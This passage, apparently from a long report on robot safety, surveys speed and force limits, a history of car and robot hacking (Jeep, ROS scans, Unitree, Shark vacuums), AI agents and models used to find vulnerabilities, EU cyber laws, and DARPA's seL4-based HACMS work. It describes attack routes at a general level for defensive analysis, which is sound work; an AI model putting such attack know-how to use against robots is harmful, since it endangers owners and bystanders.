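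So the test has to cover every way anyone can change the limit, including through the maker's update service. A limit that nobody can change remotely is the safest against attack, but if it has a flaw, somebody has to visit every robot to fix it.

### The price of a limit

Limits make robots less useful, so makers keep trying to relax them. The walls around earlier models of Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, worked whatever its software did. But Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes an Agility executive as saying that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those figures are feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

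Keeping the robot at a distance also limits the work it can do. In 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that no humanoids could safely share a space with people (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe largely by avoiding contact, but people buy humanoids to handle things, and a humanoid can't do much of that if its safety rule is to touch nothing.

Low speed limits make a robot's trips longer. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, 2026) reports that China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second near people and require that the robots can walk at 1 metre per second or more on level ground. At those speeds, a 20-metre trip takes 20 seconds through an empty building and 40 seconds beside people. If the robot slows only for the quarter of the route where someone is nearby, the trip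 takes 25 seconds.

A robot that is always slow does not need to know where people are, but one that slows down only near people has to recognise them, so its safety depends on sensors and often on learned software. Relaxing other limits, such as the use of barriers, also makes safety depend on software working correctly. Digit 5, which Agility introduced in September 2026 to work without barriers, uses AI and new sensors to detect people. It stops or sits down if it needs to avoid a collision, and sitting also leaves it less height to fall from.

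There is still little evidence for that software. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 22,000 hours. Earlier models also had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how Digit 5 behaves when people walk past it. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) nevertheless expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, before the standards are ready.

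Some jobs also need more strength than a harmless robot can have. The same Chinese standards recommend that humanoids be able to move loads of 15 kilograms. Holding up such a load takes about 147 newtons, slightly more than the 140 that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a steady push on the chest. A robot strong enough for this work can't rely on weak motors to keep people safe, so something has to control how it uses its strength.

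Physical limits also apply regardless of a movement's purpose, so they don't help with mistakes like giving the wrong medicine. Engineers now build checkers for plans written by language models, and these have to assess the task itself, which is much harder than measuring a speed.

The case for limited autonomy is therefore strongest where a robot can do its job slowly, with little force, or away from people, such as carrying laundry along a hospital corridor at night. The case is weaker for lifting a patient out of bed, which takes strength and close contact. If something goes wrong halfway through the lift, the robot can't safely let go or switch itself off.

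## From 2010: attackers take control of cars and robots

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that run its brakes, engine, locks and lights and exchange messages over an internal network. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Washington tested what an intruder on this network could do. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, they report that an attacker who controls almost any one of these computers can bypass a broad range of safety systems. They disabled the brakes, braked individual wheels and stopped the engine, whatever the driver did.

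The car's computers were barely isolated from one another. They communicated over a *Controller Area Network*, a standard that sends every message to every computer and does not verify who sent it. A brake computer therefore carries out a correctly formed command even if the command comes from the radio. The car had two such networks, but the researchers could pass messages between them through a computer connected to both.

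In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues described several ways to attack a car from outside, including through mechanics' diagnostic tools, the CD player, Bluetooth and the cellular connection. They looked for these because earlier attacks required the intruder to get into the car first, and they accepted the objection that this made the danger seem small, since someone who can get in can also cut a brake line.

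The public learned about the problem in July 2015, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee on an American motorway. The driver, a journalist from the magazine Wired, had agreed to the test. From a house miles away, Miller and Valasek switched on the wipers and then cut the transmission. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes. Many researchers took up the subject again after this attack, including Foster and Koscher (2015) in *Exploring Controller Area Networks*.

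Miller and Valasek needed two kinds of flaw. The entertainment system accepted commands from the phone network without a password, and a chip between that system and the car's internal network accepted altered software without checking where it came from. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and knew of no injuries. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the traffic the attack required. This protected every connected car at once, whereas the recall depended on owners to install an update or visit a dealer.

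The Jeep case is evidence for both sides of the dispute. The car's entertainment system had a flaw, shared with other cars, that strangers could reach from far away, as people who think failure is inevitable would expect. But the flaw was dangerous only because the entertainment system had a route to the brakes, which the designers could have closed. Engineers later did something similar on a military helicopter, which then resisted professional attackers.

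### Robots that trusted everyone

In 2017 the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that this work found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Robots offered network services without requiring a password, sent their data unencrypted and installed updates without checking who had made them. The researchers combined several flaws to change the safety settings on a Universal Robots arm built to work beside people. Limits of this kind fail once an intruder controls the main computer.

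Four of the six makers that IOActive contacted replied. Two promised fixes that they never made, and one vulnerability stayed open for more than a year before its maker patched it. In 2018 IOActive also wrote *ransomware*, software that disables a machine until its owner pays, for SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots. The ransomware disrupted the robots' operation and blocked the factory reset that would have removed it.

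As in the Triton attack, one careless setting can undo the protection a separate safety controller provides. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, describes a controller made by the German company SICK whose default password allowed people to disable safety features.

Factory robots had similar weaknesses. In 2017, Quarta and colleagues broke into an industrial robot's controller and studied how an attacker could misuse it. Changing the calibration would make the arm move slightly wrongly and spoil the products. Changing the operator's display would be more dangerous, because a worker might approach an arm that seemed to be switched off. Quarta and colleagues also surveyed experts from industry and universities. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports that 30 per cent of those experts had robots accessible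 from the internet, and 76 per cent had never had a professional security assessment.

DeMarinis and colleagues then looked for exposed research robots. Many laboratories use the Robot Operating System, or ROS, a free set of programs that carries messages between a robot's parts. Its designers deliberately left out security because they were not experts in it and expected people to use ROS on trusted networks. Anyone who can reach a robot's central ROS program can read the robot's sensors and command its motors.

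The team scanned about 3.7 billion internet addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018, and found 144, 122 and 102 exposed systems. Most were not identifiable robots. In the first scan, 37 were simulations, 37 were running no robot program, and only 19 had both sensors and motors. The scans also found two of the team's own machines, a Baxter robot and a drone, which nobody had meant to put online. With the owner's permission, the team also used the camera of a robot at another American university and moved the robot.

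In *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the scan three times in late 2023. They found 194 exposed systems on average, nearly 60 per cent more than before. Most of the increase came from 57 cleaning robots, a type absent from the earlier scans. The share of systems at research institutions fell from about 70 to 35 per cent. These numbers are tiny for the whole internet, and a scan misses robots behind a home router. The change in who owns the robots matters more, because a household, unlike a laboratory, usually has no staff who can take a robot offline.

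### Three robots and an AI agent

By 2026 the search for flaws required less skill. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave an AI agent the names of three consumer robots and let it look for ways to break in. A person supervised the agent and stepped in when its tests reached the makers' online services. The agent helped find 38 vulnerabilities, 30 of which the team rated critical or high. Most of the team worked for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and one member had led IOActive's 2017 study.

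The robots were a lawnmower from Hookii, a powered exoskeleton from Hypershell that helps its wearer walk, and a window cleaner from HOBOT. The lawnmower had a maintenance service that gave full control to anyone on the same network. Every mower also contained the same password, and the company's server still had its default administrator password. Starting from one mower, the team found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them.

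The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from strangers. Its 177 commands included several that control the motors, and an unexpected push at the hip could make the wearer fall on stairs. The team did not demonstrate such an injury, and it identified two of the 12 flaws only by reading the code. The window-cleaning robot also accepted commands from anyone in Bluetooth range, which is up to about 70 metres according to the data sheet for its radio. An attacker could turn off the suction that holds it to the glass. These robots usually also hang on a safety rope, which cannot be released through software.

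IOActive says that none of the three robots had the basic protections it had recommended nine years earlier. The makers had left out passwords, encryption and signed updates, all of which are decades old. This is the study's most damaging finding, because these flaws have nothing to do with the limits of what a checker can decide. Three robots are too few to show how common such neglect is, but they do show that some makers still sell robots without basic security.

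The evidence that AI has transformed the work is weaker. According to the abstract, finding the vulnerabilities would once have taken months of specialised research. But the team estimates that human experts would need about 33 hours of effective work, compared with about 7 for the agent, and these were not controlled measurements. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours with similar results. Alias Robotics also sells robot security products, so it benefits if people think the old defences are obsolete. Working about five times faster is still useful to an attacker, and the larger change may be that the attacker no longer needs to know much about robots.

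### Who can repair a robot

In 2025 two researchers, Makris and Finisterre, found a flaw that let an intruder take over fleets of robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. They contacted the company in May, and it stopped replying in July, so they published their findings. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes Makris asking whether the company introduced such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development. Unitree acknowledged the security problems publicly on 29 September.

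The company responded better the following year. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme, who had also worked on the Alias Robotics study, published two ways to take full control of the Unitree G1 EDU, a version of its humanoid for education and research. One attack used Bluetooth and exploited several mistakes: the robot accepted an initial message from any device, Unitree's online service gave a robot's secret key to any customer who asked, and a Wi-Fi setup program mishandled memory. Together these let a stranger control the computer that moves the robot.

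Laflamme believes one hijacked G1 could infect the next, though the only test involved two robots in one room. Unitree fixed the flaw in its online service in July, before Laflamme published. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm which version of the robot's own software was safe. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released a new version on 1 September that blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

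Companies can repair their servers much faster than the robots themselves. Each Shark vacuum cleaner had a digital certificate that identified it to the company's servers, and the servers let the holder of one certificate command other vacuums in the same region. The researcher who found this flaw saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one day. That many vacuums might have been exposed, but the count doesn't show whether any were hijacked. Shark corrected the permissions on its servers in July 2026, and owners had to do nothing. In February 2026, the owner of a DJI vacuum found that access to one machine also gave access to about 7,000 others, according to The Verge. DJI sent out repairs automatically.

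A robot that works without an online service avoids this kind of fleet attack but is harder to fix. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, let anyone on its own Wi-Fi network open its control page without a login. An intruder could then watch through the cameras, steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator and keep control. Spain's national cybersecurity agency knew of no fix.

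| Robot | Kind of flaw | Who could use it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | One password for the whole fleet | Anyone who extracts it from one mower | None reported in the March 2026 study |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | No login for Bluetooth commands | Anyone in range | Maker declined to receive reports |
| HOBOT window cleaner | No login, and updates without a signature | Anyone in range | None reported in the March 2026 study |
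| Unitree G1 EDU | Online service did not check who owned a robot; memory error | Any Unitree customer in range | Online in July 2026; robot software in September, unchecked |
| Shark vacuums | Certificates with too much power | Anyone who extracts one certificate | Online in July 2026 |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | No login on the control page | Anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi | None reported |

Hypershell told the Alias Robotics team that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". A maker that doesn't pursue such reports can't fix the flaws others find, however easy the fix might be. Other flaws from 2026 are similar. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509* describes one in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which did not check who was sending it programs. Someone on the same network could plant a program that ran with full privileges when the owner pressed a certain button.

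### What a database of flaws can count

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to its first figures, reported in Modern Robotics & A.I., 167 of the 255 records specific to robots (65.5 per cent) describe flaws that someone can attack over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found a confirmed fix for 127 (49.8 per cent), compared with 90 per cent for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety.

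These percentages describe the flaws that people have found and published. They do not show how likely a given robot is to have such a flaw, because nobody knows how many models researchers examined without finding one. Researchers also choose what to examine. A cheap vacuum with Wi-Fi is easier to buy and attack than a welding arm behind a fence, and finding a flaw in a famous humanoid brings a researcher more attention than finding one in either.

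Researchers' choice of methods also biases which flaws are recorded. In the whole database, 79.1 per cent of the 1,134 assessed records describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware. Suppose that robots had 1,000 flaws of each type, and researchers found 400 of the network flaws but only 100 of the hardware flaws. Network flaws would then make up 80 per cent of the records, although their true share was half.

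The true repair rate may be higher, because the database leaves out mistakes that makers find and fix quietly, and some repairs are never publicly confirmed. It may also be lower, because the database may omit 38 vulnerabilities reported by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They chose not to request official numbers for these from the *CVE* system, the main international catalogue, because they think it does little to get products repaired. If the new database does omit these 38 and the makers have repaired none of them, adding them would cut the repaired share to 43 per cent.

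Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues at Alias Robotics (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, started a separate collection partly because they considered existing databases biased where robots were concerned. But the founders of a new collection have interests of their own. The Robotic Hacking Community built its database with help from VicOne, a security company. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the community as "vendor-neutral", but the group's own introduction to its Robotic Hacking Village names researchers from a VicOne laboratory as the organisers. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look at how the group judged, for instance, which 81 flaws could hurt someone.

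A record of software flaws also omits dangers that involve no break-in, such as a sign or an instruction that misleads a learned controller.

### Do attackers use these flaws?

In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The dealer had installed devices that could immobilise a car if its buyer missed a payment. The attack did not require a bug, because the fleet control system was designed to accept commands from anyone with the password. The devices could not stop a car that was already running, which prevented much worse harm.

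In May 2024 attackers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes. Australia's ABC News reported that they shouted racist abuse through a robot's speaker in one house and used a robot to chase a dog in another. Ecovacs blamed passwords that owners had reused on other websites. At DEF CON that August, the researchers Giese and Luedtke showed that attackers could also hijack the company's robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones. The victims had good reason to be frightened, but a vacuum cleaner is too weak to do much physical harm.

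The Alias Robotics study also found a possible intrusion. An unidentified computer had been connected to the lawnmower company's server for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. The study does not establish whether it belonged to an intruder, a business partner or one of the company's own engineers.

Chen and colleagues tried to observe attackers directly. In November and December 2023 they put 38 decoys online that looked like robots running ROS. The decoys received more than 4,000 packets, including ordinary attacks on web servers, but no malicious traffic meant for robots. The only searches for ROS systems came from known scanning services and a Danish university.

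This is encouraging, but the decoys did not run for long. Each received about 2.8 packets a day, so 4,000 packets amount to about 1,400 days of operation for a single decoy. By the formula for failure-free testing, 1,400 days without an attack shows with 95 per cent confidence only that an exposed system is attacked less than once every 480 days or so. The 194 exposed systems in the scans could therefore still suffer up to about 150 attacks a year. The decoys also ran only a beginner's example program, so someone looking for a real robot to steal or misuse might have ignored them.

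Years of demonstrations have produced far more proof that robots are vulnerable than that attackers have hurt people with them. IOActive argues that a hacked robot could kill, but the death it cites was an accident at an Alabama factory, where an industrial robot restarted and killed a worker. Its review describes no injury from a deliberate attack, and neither does the study of the three consumer robots. Investigators could have mistaken an attack for a malfunction, however, since the 2010 car researchers wrote malicious code that erased itself after a crash.

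The same gap exists for software in general. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities. Most flaws are too hard to exploit or give criminals nothing they want. A flaw's severity is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit it. The vulnerability database Vulners lists a 2026 flaw in Universal Robots' software that lets someone run commands on a robot without logging in. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but a forecasting system estimated about a 1.5 per cent chance that anyone would exploit it within 30 days.

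The 1.4 per cent figure is the risk for a single flaw, and a robot may have many. The window cleaner had 17. If each had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of being exploited, the chance of at least one being exploited would be 1 − 0.986^17, or about 21 per cent. But the flaws are not independent, since an attacker with no interest in window cleaners will ignore all 17. The 1.4 per cent figure also comes from all kinds of software, mostly products whose owners watch for intruders more closely than the owner of a robot lawnmower does.

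Motive probably explains much of why robots are attacked less often than office computers. A criminal can sell stolen data or demand money to unlock a server, but earns nothing by making a lawnmower misbehave. Cars are worth stealing, and thieves do exploit weaknesses in keyless locks. As robots become more valuable and do work that a company can't pause, ransomware like the kind IOActive demonstrated becomes more profitable. Wartime enemies already have a motive. The low number of attacks so far therefore reflects the robots and attackers of the past decade, and the risk could rise even if the robots' software stays the same.

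### More flaws found than repaired

By mid-November 2026, catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number exploited roughly doubled, to about 1,400 if the estimate holds for all 100,000.

AI tools can also find subtler mistakes than missing passwords. On 2 December Anthropic's security researchers published tests of Claude on *logic bugs*, where a program does the wrong thing without crashing. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Claude found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints. Claude also found more than a hundred errors in a part of the Linux operating system meant to reject unsafe programs before they run. Many robots run Linux, including the Hookii lawnmower.

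After a flaw is found, programmers have to confirm it, write a correction, test that the correction breaks nothing else and get it into the machines. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of the project's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of these flaws had a recorded repair, though some of the others may have been new or repaired without an update to the ledger.

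Fixing robots can take even longer, because a fix may need testing on a moving machine and the owner may never install it. Meanwhile, an attacker can learn from the published report. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI tools turned published vulnerabilities into working attacks for an average of $2.77 each. A robot updated two months after publication is exposed to such attacks until then.

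Governments and AI companies have tried to favour repair over attack. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes an American scheme, announced in July, to share details of flaws that AI discovers and to patch them. OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Astra model to reviewing and patching code after tests showed that it could develop attacks, including two on previously unknown flaws (The Hacker News, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests*, 2026). Such limits don't bind the makers of other models, and the agent that examined the three robots is free to download.

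In principle the same tools could favour the maker, who can use them before a robot goes on sale. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a tool finds 90 per cent of them. If the maker runs the tool first and repairs what it finds, 2 flaws remain. An attacker who uses the same tool and misses the same flaws will find neither, but one whose tool misses different flaws will probably find both. Overlapping errors, which spoiled the voting programs of the 1980s, therefore help the maker here, and the maker gains by testing with many tools instead of one.

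This advantage goes only to makers who use it. Finding the lawnmower fleet's shared password did not require AI. For robots already in people's homes that get no updates and whose makers have no one to read bug reports, better bug-finding tools help only attackers.

### Two European laws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes security a legal requirement for most products with software that can connect to a device or network, including robot vacuums, robot lawnmowers and many humanoids. As adopted, the Act takes effect in stages.

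Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, and to send fuller details within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products sold before the law took effect. The reports should eventually give a better count of real attacks than security companies' databases, at least for attacks that makers notice.

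The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A maker may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, must supply it with secure default settings and must protect it against unauthorised access. It must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Every maker needs a contact point for vulnerability reports and a policy for handling them, so Hypershell's answer to the researchers would no longer be acceptable. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

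The Act has large gaps. Makers of most ordinary products may assess their own compliance. Cars fall under separate rules based on a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, and products developed only for defence are exempt. The main requirements apply to robots sold before December 2027 only if the maker later modifies them substantially. A lawnmower can last ten years, so many unprotected machines will remain in use after the law is fully in force.

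The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) deals with physical danger. As adopted, it replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and covers factory arms and mobile work robots, but not most household appliances. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could make the machine dangerous. Makers must protect safety software against deliberate corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of any interference with that software. An outside body must assess some safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

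Under this rule, the maker of a collaborative arm will have to consider the attack that IOActive carried out in 2017, because such an attack is now foreseeable. The rule does not require makers to prove that no attack can succeed, and it sets no maximum injury rate. Makers, assessors and eventually courts will therefore have to decide how much protection is enough for a 5-kilogram arm and for a humanoid that can fall on someone.

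## From 2012: mathematical proof against attack, tested on a helicopter

In 2012 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out how far engineers could prove that a vehicle would withstand attack. The programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal verification and similar methods, then had professional attackers try to break in. Its results are the strongest evidence that a connected, programmable robot can resist skilled attackers.

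### Six weeks with the source code

The programme's aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter nearly 10 metres long that can fly itself or carry pilots. DARPA hired a *red team* of professional attackers to test the original versions first. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves.

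Boeing's engineers were confident that Little Bird was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. In 2013 the red team proved them wrong and could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the break-in took less than an hour and exploited bad settings and memory errors involving other companies' components.

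HACMS then ran for three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked the rebuilt vehicles after each phase. The attackers had six weeks and all the source code and design documents. According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, they even took part in design meetings. At first they could attack only by radio, because DARPA was most worried about attacks that one person could repeat against many vehicles at once.

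In the first phase, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code in Ivory, a new programming language that prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not access. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any command that was malformed or did not come from an authorised sender. The red team failed to break into the quadcopter.

The second phase was more realistic, because few makers can afford to rewrite all their software. The researchers left the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux and gave the red team full control of it, as if a break-in had already succeeded. During one quadcopter flight, the red team destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying normally. The team could not get out of the camera's part of the computer on either aircraft.

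In February 2017 Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Arizona and faced attacks in mid-air. According to DARPA, two test pilots were on board. One attack came from an infected device in a USB socket that maintenance crews use. The other came from the camera software and was meant to send the helicopter into airspace that the testers had declared off limits. The attackers took over some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its planned course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

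Six weeks without a break-in is modest evidence of security. If the team worked 240 hours and was equally likely to succeed in each hour, the formula for failure-free testing shows with 95 per cent confidence only that such a team would need more than about 80 hours on average to break in. That is still far longer than the one hour the original helicopter lasted. The case for the rebuilt vehicles rests mainly on the proofs, which cover every possible input. The attacks checked whether the engineers had overlooked a problem with the assumptions behind the proofs.

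Most published accounts come from people who built or funded the system. But Cofer and colleagues quote the final report of the red team, which found the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". In the formally verified components it examined in the last phase, the team found no memory corruption and no break in the isolation.

### What the kernel guarantees

An operating system's *kernel* controls the memory and the processor, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls every program on the computer. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code. The mission computers on both aircraft used a much smaller kernel, seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of C. seL4 divides memory and processor time between programs and passes messages between them. Programs outside the kernel do almost everything else, such as storing files.

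Programs on seL4 can act on each other only through *capabilities*. A capability is a record in the kernel that gives a program specific rights over one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel. For example, a camera program might hold a capability that lets it send messages on one channel but not read from it.

Researchers in Australia finished the main proof about seL4 in 2009. It establishes *functional correctness*, which means that the kernel does only what its specification allows. If *B*(code) is the set of everything the C code can do, and *B*(spec) is the set of everything the specification permits, the theorem is

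*B*(code) ⊆ *B*(spec).

The specification does not allow the kernel to crash or write past the end of a block of memory, so the code can't do either. For some processors, a further proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, so a mistake in the compiler can't undo the guarantee.

Functional correctness would be of little use if the specification let any program take over any other, so researchers proved more theorems, which *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains. The theorems start from a policy, written by the system's designers, that lists what each component may do to each of the others.

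*Authority confinement* means that no component ever gains a right that the policy does not give it. *Integrity* means that a component can change only the data that the policy lets it change. For example, if the camera program's only right is to send messages to one other component, it can change only its own data, the receiver's message buffer, and whether the receiver is waiting or running.

Each guarantee would be weak without the other. Integrity stops the camera program from overwriting flight commands it has no right to change, and authority confinement stops it from acquiring that right. A separate confidentiality theorem shows that components cannot read one another's data without permission.

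Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the researchers proved properties of a single program, which they had designed with proof in mind.

### From one Linux system to isolated parts

Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer steers, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, with nothing to stop an intruder in one part from reaching the rest. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes, in slightly simplified form, how Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in four steps.

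1. They moved the whole Linux system, unchanged, into a *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a computer, and ran it on seL4. This added no security, because all the software was still together, but it made the next step possible.
2. They divided the software between two virtual machines, one for talking to the ground and one for navigating by camera. A small separate component managed the network connection that both of them used. The engineers kept the channels between these parts as narrow as possible.
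3. They rewrote the critical parts, including the code that checks commands, as small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed on Linux.
4. They assessed the security of the whole system from the strength of each part and the channels between the parts.

The research quadcopter had a similar design. Suppose an attacker controls its camera software and writes a command to fly somewhere else. The direct way to send that command to the flight computer is through the program that runs the aircraft's internal network. The camera's virtual machine has no capability for that program, so the kernel blocks the attempt.

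The attacker might then try to steal the secret key that marks a command as genuine. But the key is in the encryption component's memory, which the camera's virtual machine does not have permission to read.

The attacker's only remaining route is the channel the camera software uses to send image data to the encryption component for transmission to the ground. The attacker can send the false command over this channel, and the kernel will deliver it. But the encryption component passes only properly authenticated commands to the flight computer, so the false command never reaches it.

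The kernel's theorems guarantee that the first two attempts fail, but the third fails only if the encryption component works correctly. If a bug made that component accept the command, seL4 would deliver it to the flight computer. The design reduces the code that has to be right from all of Linux and the camera software to the kernel and a few small components, but it doesn't make every program trustworthy.

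Little Bird also used its camera to navigate, so an intruder could send false navigation data to the program that manages the mission. That program checks the data and can reject a physically impossible position, but it might accept one that is only 20 metres off.

In the final phase, the engineers added a *geofence*, a small program that overrides the others to keep the aircraft inside a set area. They proved it works correctly, and seL4 prevents other programs from altering it. The speed limiter described earlier needs the same protection.

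### What the proofs leave out

The guarantees hold only if the assumptions behind them do, and they cover only some kinds of attack.

| Assumed or left out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Radio jamming | Genuine commands never arrive, and the aircraft has to follow instructions stored in advance |
| Timing | A program may learn a secret from how long another program takes |
| Cryptography | Someone who breaks the encryption or guesses the key can send valid commands |
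| Hardware | A faulty or altered chip may not keep the programs apart |
| Start-up and connecting code | The proofs cover a model of the start-up program and only some of the code that carries messages |
| Little Bird's flight computer | It kept an ordinary commercial operating system and relied on the mission computer to keep attackers away |

Some of these gaps are closing. Abstracts from the 2026 seL4 conference describe progress on an unfinished proof that the kernel prevents information leaks through timing.

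A larger gap is that no one has proved that an attacker cannot take over Little Bird. The engineers proved facts about the kernel and some of the other components, then argued informally that these facts make the whole aircraft secure. According to abstracts from the 2025 seL4 conference, researchers were still working out how to verify a complete system to the same standard. Parts that each meet their specification can still fail in combination, as they did when the Mars Polar Lander crashed.

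Isolation also doesn't ensure that a program works correctly. With the camera software prevented from steering the aircraft, the steering software could still fly it into a power line. Engineers would need to prove separately that it won't, which is hardest for learned controllers because nobody can write an exact specification of, say, what a pedestrian looks like.

Even a perfectly verified robot may carry out a harmful command if the command is authorised. Cofer and colleagues assumed that a legitimate user of a military drone may order it to do anything, including crash. They concede that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over that user's identity. A proved kernel would not have stopped the former car dealership employee in Texas who used a working password to disable more than 100 cars, or protected the lawnmowers that all contained the same password. A weak motor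 or a geofence can still limit the damage.

Formal verification makes shared flaws rarer, but any that remain can still affect a whole fleet. If one of the proof's assumptions is false, it is probably false in every vehicle of the same design.

### The price of a proof

Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11. The team spent nine more improving its tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of the kernel. If a person-year is 1,800 hours, each line of the kernel took about two hours to prove.

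At that rate, proving the original software on Little Bird's mission computer would have taken about 96 person-years, not counting Linux. Other projects have needed about 9 to 100 lines of proof per line of code, depending on the program and what the researchers wanted to prove. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise engineers to verify only the code that security depends on, and to write the code and its proof together.

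The kernel is free to use, so a robot maker has to pay only for its own components and any redesign. Suppose a company verifies 2,000 lines of safety software at the rate seL4 was verified, and a specialist costs $200,000 a year. The proof would take 2.2 person-years and cost $440,000. That would add $4.40 per robot if the company sells 100,000, but $880 if it sells 500. The company would also have to update the proof whenever it changes the code.

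Speed is a smaller obstacle. Sending a message through seL4 takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel without a proof. The pilots of the rebuilt Little Bird noticed no difference in how it flew.

Few people can write these proofs. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, the mathematical techniques used in HACMS. DARPA's *Formal Methods Examples* acknowledges that the tools are less polished than ordinary programming tools and hard to learn. DARPA's PROVERS programme aims to let ordinary engineers use the tools and to reduce the work of repairing proofs.

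When the project began, seL4's proofs covered only 3 of the 22 Arm platforms that could run the kernel, because even a change of memory address required a specialist to update them. Gerwin Klein, one of the researchers behind seL4, reported early results at the 2025 conference. He said that the share of platforms covered had risen from 13 to 90 per cent in a year, and that the team had added a platform that needed no new proof work.

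Military projects have begun to use these tools on larger systems. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how the American company Collins Aerospace ran its drone software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. The drone completed a surveillance mission in simulation, but two of the software's programs had to run elsewhere because the kernel did not yet support the multiple processor cores the software needed.

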